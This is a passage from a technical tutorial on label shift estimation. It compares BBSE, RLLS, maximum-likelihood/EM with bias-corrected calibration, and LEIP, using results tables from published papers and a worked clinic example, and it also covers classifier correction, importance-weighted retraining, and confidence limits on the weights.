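Nearly all the experiments simulate label shift by resampling a standard dataset, so the assumption holds by construction. In a "tweak-one" shift, the experimenter sets the share of one class and divides the rest equally. In a Dirichlet shift, the experimenter draws the target proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of proportions that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how uneven the proportions are. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) gives examples for ten classes. When α is 0.1, four classes make up 99% of the data and three are practically absent. When α is 10, every class has between 6% and 13%.

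Lipton and colleagues tested BBSE on MNIST with α at 0.1, 1 and 10. The source classes were equally common, and the classifier was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They compared BBSE with kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the source images themselves resemble the target images. BBSE's error fell faster as the datasets grew. The kernel method has to invert a table of similarities between every pair of examples, so its running time grows with the cube of their number. It could handle at most about 8,000 examples, and even then they ran it only 5 times per setting, against 20 for BBSE. They could not run it on their CIFAR-10 datasets at all. On extremely small datasets BBSE did worse than the baseline, because it had to set aside half the data to measure the confusion matrix.

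Azizzadenesheli and colleagues compared RLLS with BBSE on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 source and 10,000 target images and 20 random datasets for each shift. They report that RLLS's errors in the weights were up to ten times smaller than BBSE's when the shift and the target sample were large. In one of these comparisons, the predictor was trained on deliberately unbalanced data, with half the images in one class, so σ was probably low.

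*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) reports a separate comparison, with a much smaller advantage on CIFAR-10. The comparison also covers CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and photographs of the retina in five grades of diabetic eye disease. The table gives the median squared error per weight over 100 runs, with α at 0.1 for the two CIFAR datasets. For the retinal images, the share of healthy eyes rose from 73% to 90%.

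| Dataset | Held-out labelled images | BBSE, hard | BBSE, soft | RLLS, hard | RLLS, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 | 0.00125 | 0.00092 | 0.00124 | 0.00090 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 0.587 | 0.443 | 0.377 | 0.288 |
| Retinal images | 500 | 0.319 | 0.104 | 0.051 | 0.036 |

On CIFAR-10, a typical error is about 0.03 for weights that average 1, and the penalty makes almost no difference, as expected when Δ is below σ. On CIFAR-100, even the best of these methods is typically off by more than 0.5. RLLS also helps a lot on the retinal images when there are only 500 labelled examples, but with 1,500 its soft version is hardly better than soft BBSE (0.024 against 0.026).

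Soft outputs did better than hard ones in every row of this table, but Zhang and colleagues found that hard RLLS had the lower error on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 held-out images and α at 0.1. They also criticise the usual practice of sampling the target with replacement, which can repeat the same images many times when the shift is extreme, and they sample without replacement instead.

Their most useful result for practice comes from including the simplest method, which uses the shares of predicted classes as the estimated class proportions, without correction. The table gives the mean squared error of the weights, multiplied by 1,000, over 50 random shifts. RLLS uses hard outputs here.

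| Dataset and held-out labelled images | Large shift (α = 0.1): counting | Large shift: RLLS | Small shift (α = 10): counting | Small shift: RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 13.3 | 13.1 | 0.60 | 4.89 |
| MNIST, 2,000 | 11.5 | 2.32 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 53.2 | 6.68 | 1.41 | 2.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 49.6 | 2.61 | 1.29 | 1.10 |

For small shifts, counting has a lower error than RLLS in three of the four rows, and with 500 labelled digits its error is one eighth as large. The classifier's mistakes bias the counts, and more labelled data barely helps, but the bias is small when the proportions have hardly changed. Correcting for it adds noise from the confusion matrix, which can cause more error than the bias. These results support Lipton and colleagues' suggestion that, for populations that change only occasionally, one should test for a shift first and correct the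 classifier only after detecting one.

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues retrained MNIST classifiers with the estimated weights, using a balanced target and 1,000 source images in which five of the ten digits each made up 1%. With very few target images, ignoring the weights gave the best accuracy. Between 10 and 500 images, it was best to apply them partially (λ between 0 and 1), and above 1,000 it was best to apply them in full. With better predictors, full weighting became the best choice at a smaller number of target images. They caution that an unweighted classifier sometimes beats both RLLS and BBSE, and that real data usually violate the label shift assumption.

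### Many classes with few examples

A confusion matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 entries. With 5,000 held-out images, each column of 100 entries is estimated from only 50 images, so most entries are zero or are based on one or two mistakes.

Bayesian versions of BBSE avoid inverting such a matrix. Ziegler and Czyż treat both the confusion matrix and the target proportions as unknown, and calculate which combinations of the two could plausibly have produced the observed counts. This gives a range of plausible proportions, none of them negative. If the classifier can't tell two classes apart, the range for each stays wide, but the estimates for the other classes can still be precise. In their simulations with five classes, 1,000 labelled and 500 unlabelled examples, and a classifier that was right 85% of the time, the Bayesian estimate was about as accurate as BBSE's. It did better than BBSE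 when the classifier had fewer outputs than there were classes.

Kimura (2025), in *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry*, adds information about which classes are alike. A graph links each class to its nearest neighbours, which for CIFAR-100 are the eight classes whose names are closest in meaning according to CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. Before seeing any data, the method assumes that linked classes have similar proportions. It also assumes that, within each column of the confusion matrix, the classifier predicts linked classes at similar rates. Estimates for classes with few examples can then use data from neighbouring classes, and the method learns from the data how strongly to smooth. A wrong graph biases the estimates, but Kimura proves that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the total number of examples N grows.

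Kimura compared the methods using 5,000 held-out images and 10,000 target images. The error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and true proportions, which is at most 2 if the estimates are valid proportions.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.038 | 0.112 | 1.62 |
| RLLS | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.92 |
| Graph-smoothed | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.22 |

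The improvement on CIFAR-100 is large, but there are reasons to wait for a replication. Kimura reports an error of 2.10 for the iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues, which is impossible because that procedure always returns valid proportions. The target sample must also repeat the same images many times, because its most common class should supply about 2,300 of the 10,000 images and the CIFAR-100 test set has only 100 images of each class. The target proportions decline with the class number, so nothing in the simulation makes similar classes similarly common. If the gain is real, it probably comes mainly from smoothing the confusion matrix.

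## Estimating the proportions by maximum likelihood

BBSE summarises the target data as k numbers, either the shares of the predicted classes or the average probabilities. Maximum Likelihood Label Shift (MLLS) uses the classifier's probabilities for each input and finds the class proportions that make the target inputs most likely.

Under label shift, an input x occurs in the target with probability Σ_y p(x|y) · p_t(y). Nobody knows p(x|y) for an X-ray, but by Bayes' rule it equals p_s(y|x) · p_s(x) / p_s(y), so

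p_t(x) = p_s(x) · Σ_y p_s(y|x) · w(y).

The factor p_s(x) is the same for all weights, so it can't affect which weights fit best. MLLS replaces p_s(y|x) with the classifier's probability f_y(x) and, for m target inputs, finds the weights that maximise

(1/m) Σᵢ log Σ_y f_y(xᵢ) · w(y).

The weights can't be negative, and the target proportions they imply must add up to 1.

If a share q of the clinic's patients is ill, this average is 0.24 · log(0.1 + 0.7q) + 0.76 · log(0.9 − 0.7q), plus a constant. It is highest when the expected flag rate, 0.1 + 0.7q, equals the observed 24%, which again gives 20% ill. At a flag rate of 8%, BBSE gives −3% and MLLS gives 0%. The MLLS estimate is a possible proportion, but a developer who sees only that estimate misses the negative value, which could have been a warning.

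### The expectation-maximisation procedure

Saerens and colleagues find the maximum with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with missing data. The missing data here are the target labels.

1. Start with the source proportions as the estimate.
2. For each target input, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by that class's estimated proportion divided by its source proportion. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
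3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all target inputs. The averages are the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

| Round | Estimate before | Chance of illness with a cough | Chance without a cough | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 47% | 2.4% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 13.1% | 55% | 3.2% | 15.6% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 60% | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Limit | 20% | 67% | 5.3% | 20% |

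After ten rounds the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of 20%. It stays there because, of every 100 patients, the 24 with a cough now contribute 16 ill patients and the other 76 contribute 4, for a total of 20.

Averaging the classifier's probabilities over the target would give only 13.1%. Those probabilities still reflect the source proportion of 10%, which pulls the average towards it. In the clinic, the average moves by only 31% of any change in the true proportion, so it would be 38% even if every patient were ill.

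Saerens and colleagues warned that their EM procedure might stop at a local maximum. Later authors proved that the objective is concave, so every local maximum is global and any standard optimiser can replace EM. In their retrospective, Saerens and Decaestecker point out that EM still cannot move away from an estimate that puts every input in one class, because step 2 multiplies the other classes' probabilities by zero. They also cite a case in which EM exaggerated the adjustment, and ask whether stopping early would help.

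The likelihood also provides a test for a shift. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the target data at the estimated proportions and at the source proportions. If nothing has changed, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 1,000 patients in the clinic, the statistic is about 32, which exceeds the 5% significance threshold of 3.84 for two classes.

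Saerens and colleagues tried these methods on artificial data with two classes, using a neural network trained on 500 examples of each. At the 1% level, the test detected all 80 shifts and raised no false alarms in 10 unshifted samples. When the true share of one class was 10%, the EM estimates averaged 14.7% and the confusion matrix estimates averaged 18.1%. But they measured the confusion matrix on the training set, which made the matrix method correct too little and biased the comparison in favor of EM.

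### Why an ordinary neural network fails

BBSE can correct for a biased classifier, but MLLS assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. With the miscalibrated model that gives the clinic's coughing patients a 90% chance of illness and everyone else 1%, BBSE still estimates that 20% are ill, but MLLS estimates 25%. On the source population, where 10% are ill, MLLS estimates 18%, so it reports a shift when nothing has changed. Adding more patients would make these MLLS estimates more precise but would not correct them.

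Neural networks are often miscalibrated in this way. A network computes a score z for each class, exponentiates the scores, and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. The popular remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number, the temperature T, which the developer chooses to make the held-out labels as likely as possible. This can correct general overconfidence, but not a tendency to favour particular classes. In the clinic, the correct figure is 47%, but no temperature can bring 90% below 50%.

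Bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS) adds a constant b for each class:

fᵢ(x) = exp(zᵢ/T + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T + bⱼ).

With two classes, this is a straight-line correction to the log-odds. Dividing the clinic's log-odds by 1.9 and subtracting 1.28 turns 90% into 47% and 1% into 2.4%, and MLLS then gives an estimate of 20%.

The method comes from *EM with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020), another version of the paper that supplied the comparison of BBSE and RLLS above. The table gives the average squared error per weight over 100 runs. For the CIFAR datasets, the numbers of held-out and target images are equal. In the retinal data, the share of healthy eyes falls from 73% to 50%. BBSE and RLLS use soft outputs.

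| Method and calibration | CIFAR-10, large shift (α = 0.1), 8,000 images | CIFAR-100, large shift (α = 0.1), 10,000 | CIFAR-100, small shift (α = 10), 10,000 | Retinal images, 1,500 held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLLS, none | 0.0206 | 2.08 | 0.366 | 0.389 |
| MLLS, temperature scaling | 0.0240 | 0.651 | 0.145 | 0.334 |
| MLLS, BCTS | 0.0005 | 0.256 | 0.095 | 0.304 |
| BBSE, none | 0.0019 | 0.836 | 0.149 | 0.815 |
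| BBSE, BCTS | 0.0019 | 0.592 | 0.101 | 0.887 |
| RLLS, none | 0.0019 | 0.571 | 0.107 | 0.670 |
| RLLS, BCTS | 0.0019 | 0.473 | 0.083 | 0.736 |

On CIFAR-10, uncalibrated MLLS has about ten times the error of BBSE, but calibrating with BCTS reduces this to about a quarter of BBSE's error. Temperature scaling makes MLLS slightly worse than no calibration. Alexandari and colleagues found that temperature scaling left a systematic bias, meaning that the average predicted probability of a class differed from the share of images in that class.

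The results in the other columns are more mixed. RLLS with calibrated outputs does best when the shift on CIFAR-100 is small. On the retinal images, MLLS beats both matrix methods even without calibration. With only 500 held-out retinal images, the average error of uncalibrated BBSE with hard outputs is 696, presumably because the matrix was close to non-invertible in some runs.

Alexandari and colleagues also changed the source proportions in step 2 of MLLS, replacing the shares of the labels with the classifier's average probabilities on held-out source data. They proved that, with unlimited data, this is the only choice for which MLLS estimates no shift when none has occurred. For the overconfident model in the clinic, this average is 16%. MLLS then correctly estimates no shift on the source population, but in the target its estimated weight for the ill is 1.47 rather than 2, so calibration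 is still necessary.

Using average probabilities instead of label shares may not always improve the estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, with an uncalibrated network, 500 held-out digits and large shifts. The mean squared error was 0.0139 with average probabilities and 0.0006 with label shares. Alexandari and colleagues, however, had found that label shares could do serious harm when the calibration lacked a bias correction. Nobody seems to have explained the disagreement. With BCTS the choice hardly matters, because fitting the constants makes the average probabilities equal the label shares on the held-out data.

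### Matching distributions

The contrast between the two methods is smaller than it looks. Garg and colleagues describe both as ways of matching distributions. Let z be anything computed from the input x, such as the predicted class or the full list of probabilities. Under label shift, the distribution of z within each class stays the same, so the correct weights satisfy

p_t(z) = Σ_y p_s(z, y) · w(y) for every value of z.

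An estimator then involves two choices: what to use as z, and how to solve the equations.

BBSE uses the predicted class as z, which gives k equations, and solves them by inverting the confusion matrix. MLLS uses the whole list of probabilities as z, which can take a practically unlimited number of values. With finite data, no weights satisfy all the resulting equations exactly, so MLLS minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This is the same as maximising the likelihood.

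This also explains why calibration matters. To maximise the likelihood, we need the probability of each class given z, which is what a calibrated classifier outputs. The classifier doesn't have to match the true p_s(y|x). The clinic's model uses only whether a patient coughs, but MLLS still gives the right answer because the model is calibrated.

That model also shows how a confusion matrix can calibrate a classifier. Dividing each row of the matrix by its total gives the share of each true class among the inputs with a given prediction. For illness, the clinic's shares are 47% and 2.4%. A model that outputs these shares as its probabilities is calibrated, whatever the original probabilities were. It is coarse, however, because it gives the same probabilities to every input with the same predicted class.

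Garg and colleagues fed these coarse probabilities into MLLS to separate the effect of the objective from that of the information. The hybrid performed about as well as BBSE in all their experiments. This is almost inevitable, because when inverting the matrix gives valid proportions, they match the predicted shares exactly and so also maximise the likelihood. The two methods can differ only when BBSE returns a negative weight. So MLLS is more accurate than BBSE because it uses the detail in the probabilities, which BBSE discards.

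The clinic example with mild and severe coughs shows roughly how much this detail improves the estimate. In the source, 74% of patients with severe coughs are ill, as are 29% of those with mild coughs and 2.4% of the rest. A classifier that must pick one class therefore labels only the patients with severe coughs as ill. The table gives the standard error of the estimated share of ill patients, in percentage points, for 1,000 target patients and a source sample large enough for its own errors not to matter.

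| Method | 20% of target patients ill | 90% ill |
|---|---|---|
| BBSE, hard outputs | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| BBSE, soft outputs | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| MLLS | 1.8 | 2.0 |

For the moderate shift, soft BBSE is practically as precise as MLLS. For the extreme shift, soft BBSE would need about 40% more patients to match MLLS, and hard BBSE would need more than two and a half times as many patients as MLLS.

### What the theory guarantees

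Garg and colleagues prove that, under label shift, the MLLS estimate converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated on the source and the distributions of its outputs for the different classes are linearly independent. For a calibrated classifier, linear independence is equivalent to having an invertible soft confusion matrix. BBSE also requires an invertible confusion matrix, so calibration is the only additional condition for MLLS.

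Calibration must hold for the whole list of probabilities. Calibrating each class separately, so that inputs given a 30% chance of the class belong to it 30% of the time, isn't enough. In *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, Alexandre Lecestre similarly finds that full calibration gives the same rate of convergence as a perfect classifier, though possibly with a much worse constant, while class-by-class calibration removes one source of error and leaves another.

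With finite data and imperfect calibration, Garg and colleagues split the error into two parts. Leaving out constants, and provided that the weighted probabilities never come too close to zero,

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ (1/σ_f) · (1/√m + calibration error).

The first term in the brackets is sampling error, which halves when the developer collects four times as many target inputs. The second term doesn't depend on the size of the target sample. It contains a part that shrinks as 1/√n with the number n of held-out labels, plus the error that remains even with the best settings of the chosen calibration method. For the clinic's 90% and 1% model, temperature scaling would always leave some of this remaining error, while BCTS could remove it.

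The quantity σ_f measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from the maximum. It has the same role as the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix in BBSE, and merging outputs can only reduce it. Garg and colleagues tested this on two overlapping bell curves, where they knew the true probabilities. They sorted the probabilities into bins and replaced each one with its bin's average. More bins gave a larger σ_f and a smaller error, and the confusion matrix did worse than four bins. With real data, adding bins eventually stops helping, because narrow bins contain few examples and the calibration starts to fit noise.

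They also ran MLLS with BCTS on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 100 simulated datasets for each size of shift. It had the lowest error throughout. Its mean squared error was between a tenth and half that of the matrix methods, and the advantage was greatest for large shifts. Label shift held exactly in all these simulations.

### A few bad inputs

Real target data contain some inputs that belong to none of the known classes, such as a blurred scan or a photograph in the wrong folder. Maximum likelihood estimates can be very sensitive to such inputs, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. Lecestre shows that MLLS is less sensitive than this suggests, because its estimate coincides with that of a method designed for robustness. That method compares candidate distributions using a bounded function instead of the logarithm, so no single input can contribute more than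 a fixed amount.

Suppose the classifier is perfect and a share ε of the target inputs comes from some other distribution, no matter which. Let p be the true class proportions among the remaining inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

C · ‖p̂ − p‖₁² ≤ ε + (k · log(m/k) + ξ) / m,

where ‖p̂ − p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors in the proportions and C depends on how distinct the classes are. The estimate is about as good as with clean data as long as ε is small compared with k · log(m/k)/m. For two classes and 1,000 inputs, that is about 1.2%. With a million inputs it is about 0.003%, so in a very large sample even rare contamination can cause more error than chance does.

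The bound describes how the error grows, but one of the constants in its proof is 2.1 million, so it isn't useful for calculating how large the error is. A direct calculation for the clinic is more reassuring, because if 1% of the patients were strangers who all coughed, the estimate would rise only from 20% to about 21%. In the dusty autumn, however, about 7% of patients cough only because of the dust, which doubles the estimate from 10% to 20%.

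Lecestre also bounds the effect of errors in the classifier's probabilities, and this bound grows with the largest importance weight. Small errors about a rare class may therefore do little harm until the class becomes common. He presents his results as support for Saerens and colleagues' observation that EM was more robust than the confusion matrix method. The results explain why MLLS tolerates imperfect probabilities, but they don't show that BBSE is less robust, because he proves no corresponding bound for it.

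### Updating the proportions one input at a time

MLLS gives every input equal influence from the start, including those the classifier is unsure about. LEIP (Label shift Estimation with Incremental Prior update), a method from Zhang and colleagues, starts with the inputs the classifier is most confident about.

1. Find the class that the classifier recognises least often on held-out data. If it recognises 80% of that class, select the 80% of target inputs with the highest top probabilities.
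2. Count the predicted classes among the selected inputs. Their shares are the first estimate.
3. Take the remaining inputs in order, most confident first. Adjust each one's probabilities to the current estimate, as in step 2 of EM, then add its most likely class to the count and update the estimate.
4. Adjust every target input to the final estimate and count the most likely classes once more.

LEIP counts classes instead of averaging probabilities, so it only needs the most likely class to be right after each adjustment. Zhang and colleagues call this a weaker requirement than full calibration. The table gives their mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000, for all three methods with BCTS.

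| Dataset and held-out labelled images | Large shift (α = 0.1): RLLS | MLLS | LEIP | Small shift (α = 10): RLLS | MLLS | LEIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 10.1 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 4.32 | 3.99 | 3.02 |
| MNIST, 2,000 | 2.58 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 7.44 | 4.97 | 3.83 | 4.53 | 3.94 | 2.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 2.39 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

LEIP has the lowest error in every row, but for small shifts with few labels, the uncorrected counts given earlier from the same experiments have even lower error. Under large shifts, RLLS did better than both MLLS and LEIP without calibration or with temperature scaling alone. RLLS also matched MLLS on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where Alexandari and colleagues' results suggest that MLLS should do clearly better. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and constant, reduced the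 error of MLLS there from 2.81 to 1.03.

The results for LEIP come from two datasets on which the classifiers are usually right and confident, as Zhang and colleagues assume. LEIP can fail when this assumption doesn't hold, as in the clinic. With a calibrated model, even coughing patients have only a 47% chance of illness, so the most likely class is always "healthy". If LEIP starts with the patients who don't cough, its first estimate is 0% ill, and no later adjustment can change it. Even if we gave it the correct 20%, the last step would count all the coughing patients as ill and return 24%. More data will not correct these errors when classes overlap.

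### Choosing a method

MLLS with BCTS is the sensible default for a developer who has predicted probabilities and a few thousand held-out labels, especially if the shift may be large. LEIP is worth trying when the classifier is very accurate. With a hundred classes and a small shift, Alexandari and colleagues' results favour RLLS on calibrated probabilities. BBSE and hard RLLS suit a model that outputs only a predicted class or that the developer can't calibrate well. BBSE also has the simpler guarantee, since it doesn't depend on calibration, which nobody can fully verify from a finite sample.

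An easy check is to run MLLS on held-out source examples not used for calibration, with the label shares as the source proportions. It should return roughly those proportions. Alexandari and colleagues found that the likelihood of held-out labels was a better guide for comparing calibration methods than expected calibration error, a common measure that considers only the class with the highest probability.

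Both methods take little compute, so one can run both and compare the estimates. When the clinic records mild and severe coughs in the dusty autumn, hard BBSE uses only the severe ones and gives the correct 10%, while MLLS also uses the mild ones and gives 16%. With 1,000 patients, sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the calibration passes its check, label shift probably doesn't hold, but the gap alone can't show which estimate is more accurate.

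## Correcting the classifier and stating the uncertainty

A developer who has estimated the importance weights can correct the classifier by adjusting its predicted probabilities or by retraining it on weighted examples.

### Adjusting the predicted probabilities

Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives the target probabilities directly from the source ones:

p_t(y|x) = w(y) · p_s(y|x) / Σₖ w(k) · p_s(k|x).

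The corrected classifier multiplies each class's probability by its final weight and rescales the results, as in step 2 of the EM procedure. Here is the calculation for a coughing patient in the clinic.

| | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Source probability | 47% | 53% |
| Weight | 2 | 0.89 |
| Product | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Target probability | 67% | 33% |

For a patient without a cough, the correction raises the estimated chance of illness from 2.4% to 5.3%. The uncorrected model gives nobody more than a 47% chance of illness, so a doctor who treats above 50% would treat nobody and be wrong about the 20% of patients who are ill. With the corrected probabilities, the doctor treats everyone who coughs and is wrong about 12% of patients: 4% who are ill but don't cough and 8% who cough but are healthy. With two classes, the correction is equivalent to moving the threshold on the old probabilities,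 here from 50% down to 31%.

The formula needs correct source probabilities as well as correct weights. The miscalibrated model that gives coughing patients a 90% chance of illness would give them 95% after the correction, when the true figure is 67%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, bound the error in the corrected probabilities. If κ is the largest weight divided by the smallest non-zero one, then

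target error ≤ 2κ · (source calibration error) + 2 · (largest error in a weight) / (smallest non-zero weight),

where the target and source errors are sums of absolute errors over the classes.

In the clinic κ is only 2.25. But if an outbreak raised pneumonia from 0.1% to 5% of a hospital's patients, κ would be about 53. A patient whose chance of pneumonia was 1% before the outbreak would then have a 35% chance. If the model's original estimate had been 2%, the corrected figure would be 52%. So a calibration error of one percentage point, which would normally go unnoticed, could change a patient's treatment during the outbreak.

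Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore group the model's outputs into bins and replace each output with the class frequencies measured in its bin. The reweighting formula holds exactly for the true bin frequencies, whatever the quality of the model. The error in the measured frequencies depends mainly on how many held-out examples each bin contains. They tried this on white wines rated good or not, where the share of good wines rose from 20% to 50%. With ten bins, the corrected probabilities came close to the observed frequencies, while the uncorrected ones did not. The method is less practical with many classes, because the number of bins needed to cover all combinations of probabilities grows quickly.

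### Retraining with weights

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each training label. Weighted training multiplies each example's loss by the weight of its class. Under label shift, this is like training the model on labelled target data. For the cough model, it gives the same result as adjusting the probabilities does.

Retraining with weights has an advantage when the model is too simple to fit all the data. If the model draws a straight boundary where the classes need a curved one, it must make mistakes somewhere, and the weights move those mistakes to classes that are rare in the target data. Adjusting the outputs afterwards can't move the boundary in this way. Lipton and colleagues retrained their classifiers with estimated weights and reported better predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

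However, Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect fades when a large network trains for long enough. Such a network can classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to choose which mistakes to make. If a correctly classified example's score for the true class is m higher than its score for the other class, its loss is roughly e^(−m). Multiplying this loss by a weight of 256 has the same effect as reducing m by log 256, or about 5.5. That is a large reduction early in training, but the network can keep lowering its loss by scaling up all its scores, and 5.5 matters less as the scores grow. Earlier work had proved that, for linear models on separable data, the boundary settles where the gap between the classes is widest, whatever the weights.

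Byrd and Lipton trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using 17 weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data (epochs), the effect had disappeared for most weightings. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting points. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness.

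Cats and dogs may be a poor test, because a clear photograph of a cat shows a cat however common dogs are. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels in each class to make the labels uncertain. The weights still made little difference, because the network could memorise the flipped labels. When they simulated a correction for label shift with all ten classes, the gain in accuracy appeared early and then faded. In the clinic, by contrast, no model can separate the ill from the healthy by cough alone, so the weights keep their full effect.

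Some training choices preserve part of the effect of weighting. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, does so by stopping the scores from growing indefinitely. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helps, though Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, does not help. Stopping training early also works. Lipton and colleagues had trained for only 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, whereas some networks needed up to 200 for their test accuracy to settle. The language model BERT usually needs three or four epochs of fine-tuning, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 to settle.

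So weighting can still work in a short training run, but the strength of the correction then depends on the weights, when training stops and how strong the penalty is. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later supported this with a formal account of why the effect fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weighting can still matter when training stops after a finite number of steps, through its effect on the gap between the classes and how well it balances source and target.

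Leaving out training examples does change what a large network learns, and Byrd and Lipton suggest it as an alternative when data are plentiful. To raise the share of ill patients from 10% to 20%, a clinic with 100 ill and 900 healthy patients would have to discard 500 of the healthy ones. For a large network, adjusting the predicted probabilities is usually the better first choice because it discards no data, takes almost no computation, and applies exactly the weights the developer estimated.

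### When correction does harm

If the class proportions haven't changed, the estimated weights differ from 1 only because of noise. In the clinic, the doctor treats coughing patients whenever the estimated share of ill patients is above 11.1%, the share at which a coughing patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. Suppose the true share is still 10%. Even if the clinic knows the confusion matrix exactly, an estimate from 1,000 patients a week has a standard error of 1.7 points. In about a quarter of weeks, the estimate therefore exceeds 11.1% and the doctor treats people who are more likely healthy than ill. With 100 patients a week, this happens in about 42% of weeks.

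Lipton and colleagues suggest testing for a shift first and correcting the classifier only if the test detects one. With a test at the 5% level, the clinic would start treating coughing patients unnecessarily in only about 2.5% of weeks. The test would also prevent some useful corrections. If the share of ill patients rose to 12%, a test on 1,000 patients would miss the change more than three times out of four. But missing it would only raise the doctor's error rate from 11.2% to 12%.

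Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use partial weighting when there are few target examples, which is a softer version of the same idea. Neither approach helps if the shift is real but isn't label shift. In the dusty autumn, a flagged patient has a 33% chance of illness, but the uncorrected model estimates 47%, and the correction raises this to 67%. The gate should therefore also check the label shift assumption, for example with the kernel residual test.

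### How precise is the 20%?

The clinic's margin of 5 points either way combines the errors in three measured rates: the flag rate r in the target, and the flag rates a and b among the ill and the healthy in the source. The estimated share of ill patients is

q = (r − b) / (a − b) = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 20%.

If the clinic knows a and b exactly, the only error is in r. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of r is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 1000), or 1.35 points. Dividing by 0.70 gives a standard error of 1.93 points for q, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points. Across that interval, a flagged patient's chance of illness ranges from 61% to 71%, so sampling error of this size would not change the doctor's decision.

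Errors in the confusion matrix add to this. An error in a changes q by 0.2/0.7 times its size, and an error in b changes q by 0.8/0.7 times its size. The table assumes 1,000 held-out patients, and all errors are in percentage points.

| Rate | Patients behind it | Standard error of the rate | Resulting error in q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, target (24%) | 1,000 | 1.35 | 1.93 |
| Flagged among the ill (80%) | 100 | 4.0 | 1.14 |
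| Flagged among the healthy (10%) | 900 | 1.0 | 1.14 |
| All three together | | | 2.5 |

The errors are independent, so their squares add, and the interval widens from ±3.8 to ±4.9 points. With unlimited target patients, it would still be ±3.2 points.

### Guaranteed limits on the weights

These intervals are approximate and become unreliable when counts are small, as many are in a large confusion matrix. Li and colleagues instead derive limits that hold for any sample size. They start with an exact confidence interval for each of the k² entries of the matrix and each of the k output frequencies. To be 95% confident that all the intervals contain their true values, they divide the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the intervals. The clinic has six intervals, so each needs a confidence level of about 99.2%.

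| Share of patients | Measured | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Source: ill and flagged | 8% | 5.9% to 10.5% |
| Source: healthy and flagged | 9% | 6.8% to 11.6% |
| Source: ill and not flagged | 2% | 1.0% to 3.5% |
| Source: healthy and not flagged | 81% | 77.5% to 84.2% |
| Target: flagged | 24% | 20.5% to 27.7% |
| Target: not flagged | 76% | 72.3% to 79.5% |

The true weights satisfy C·w = μ, and they can't be negative. So if we replace every matrix entry in a row with its lower limit, the left-hand side can't exceed the upper limit of that row's output frequency. With the upper limits of the entries, it can't fall below the lower limit of the frequency. For the flagged patients, this gives

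0.059 · w(ill) + 0.068 · w(healthy) ≤ 0.277

0.105 · w(ill) + 0.116 · w(healthy) ≥ 0.205.

The unflagged patients give two more inequalities in the same way. Li and colleagues prove that the weights satisfying all of the inequalities are exactly the non-negative weights that some matrix and some frequencies within the intervals could produce. The inequalities therefore keep all the information in the intervals.

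The limits for each weight are the smallest and largest values it can take while satisfying every inequality. Finding each limit requires solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, so k classes require 2k of them. For the clinic, w(ill) lies between 0.83 and 3.90, and w(healthy) between 0.70 and 1.01.

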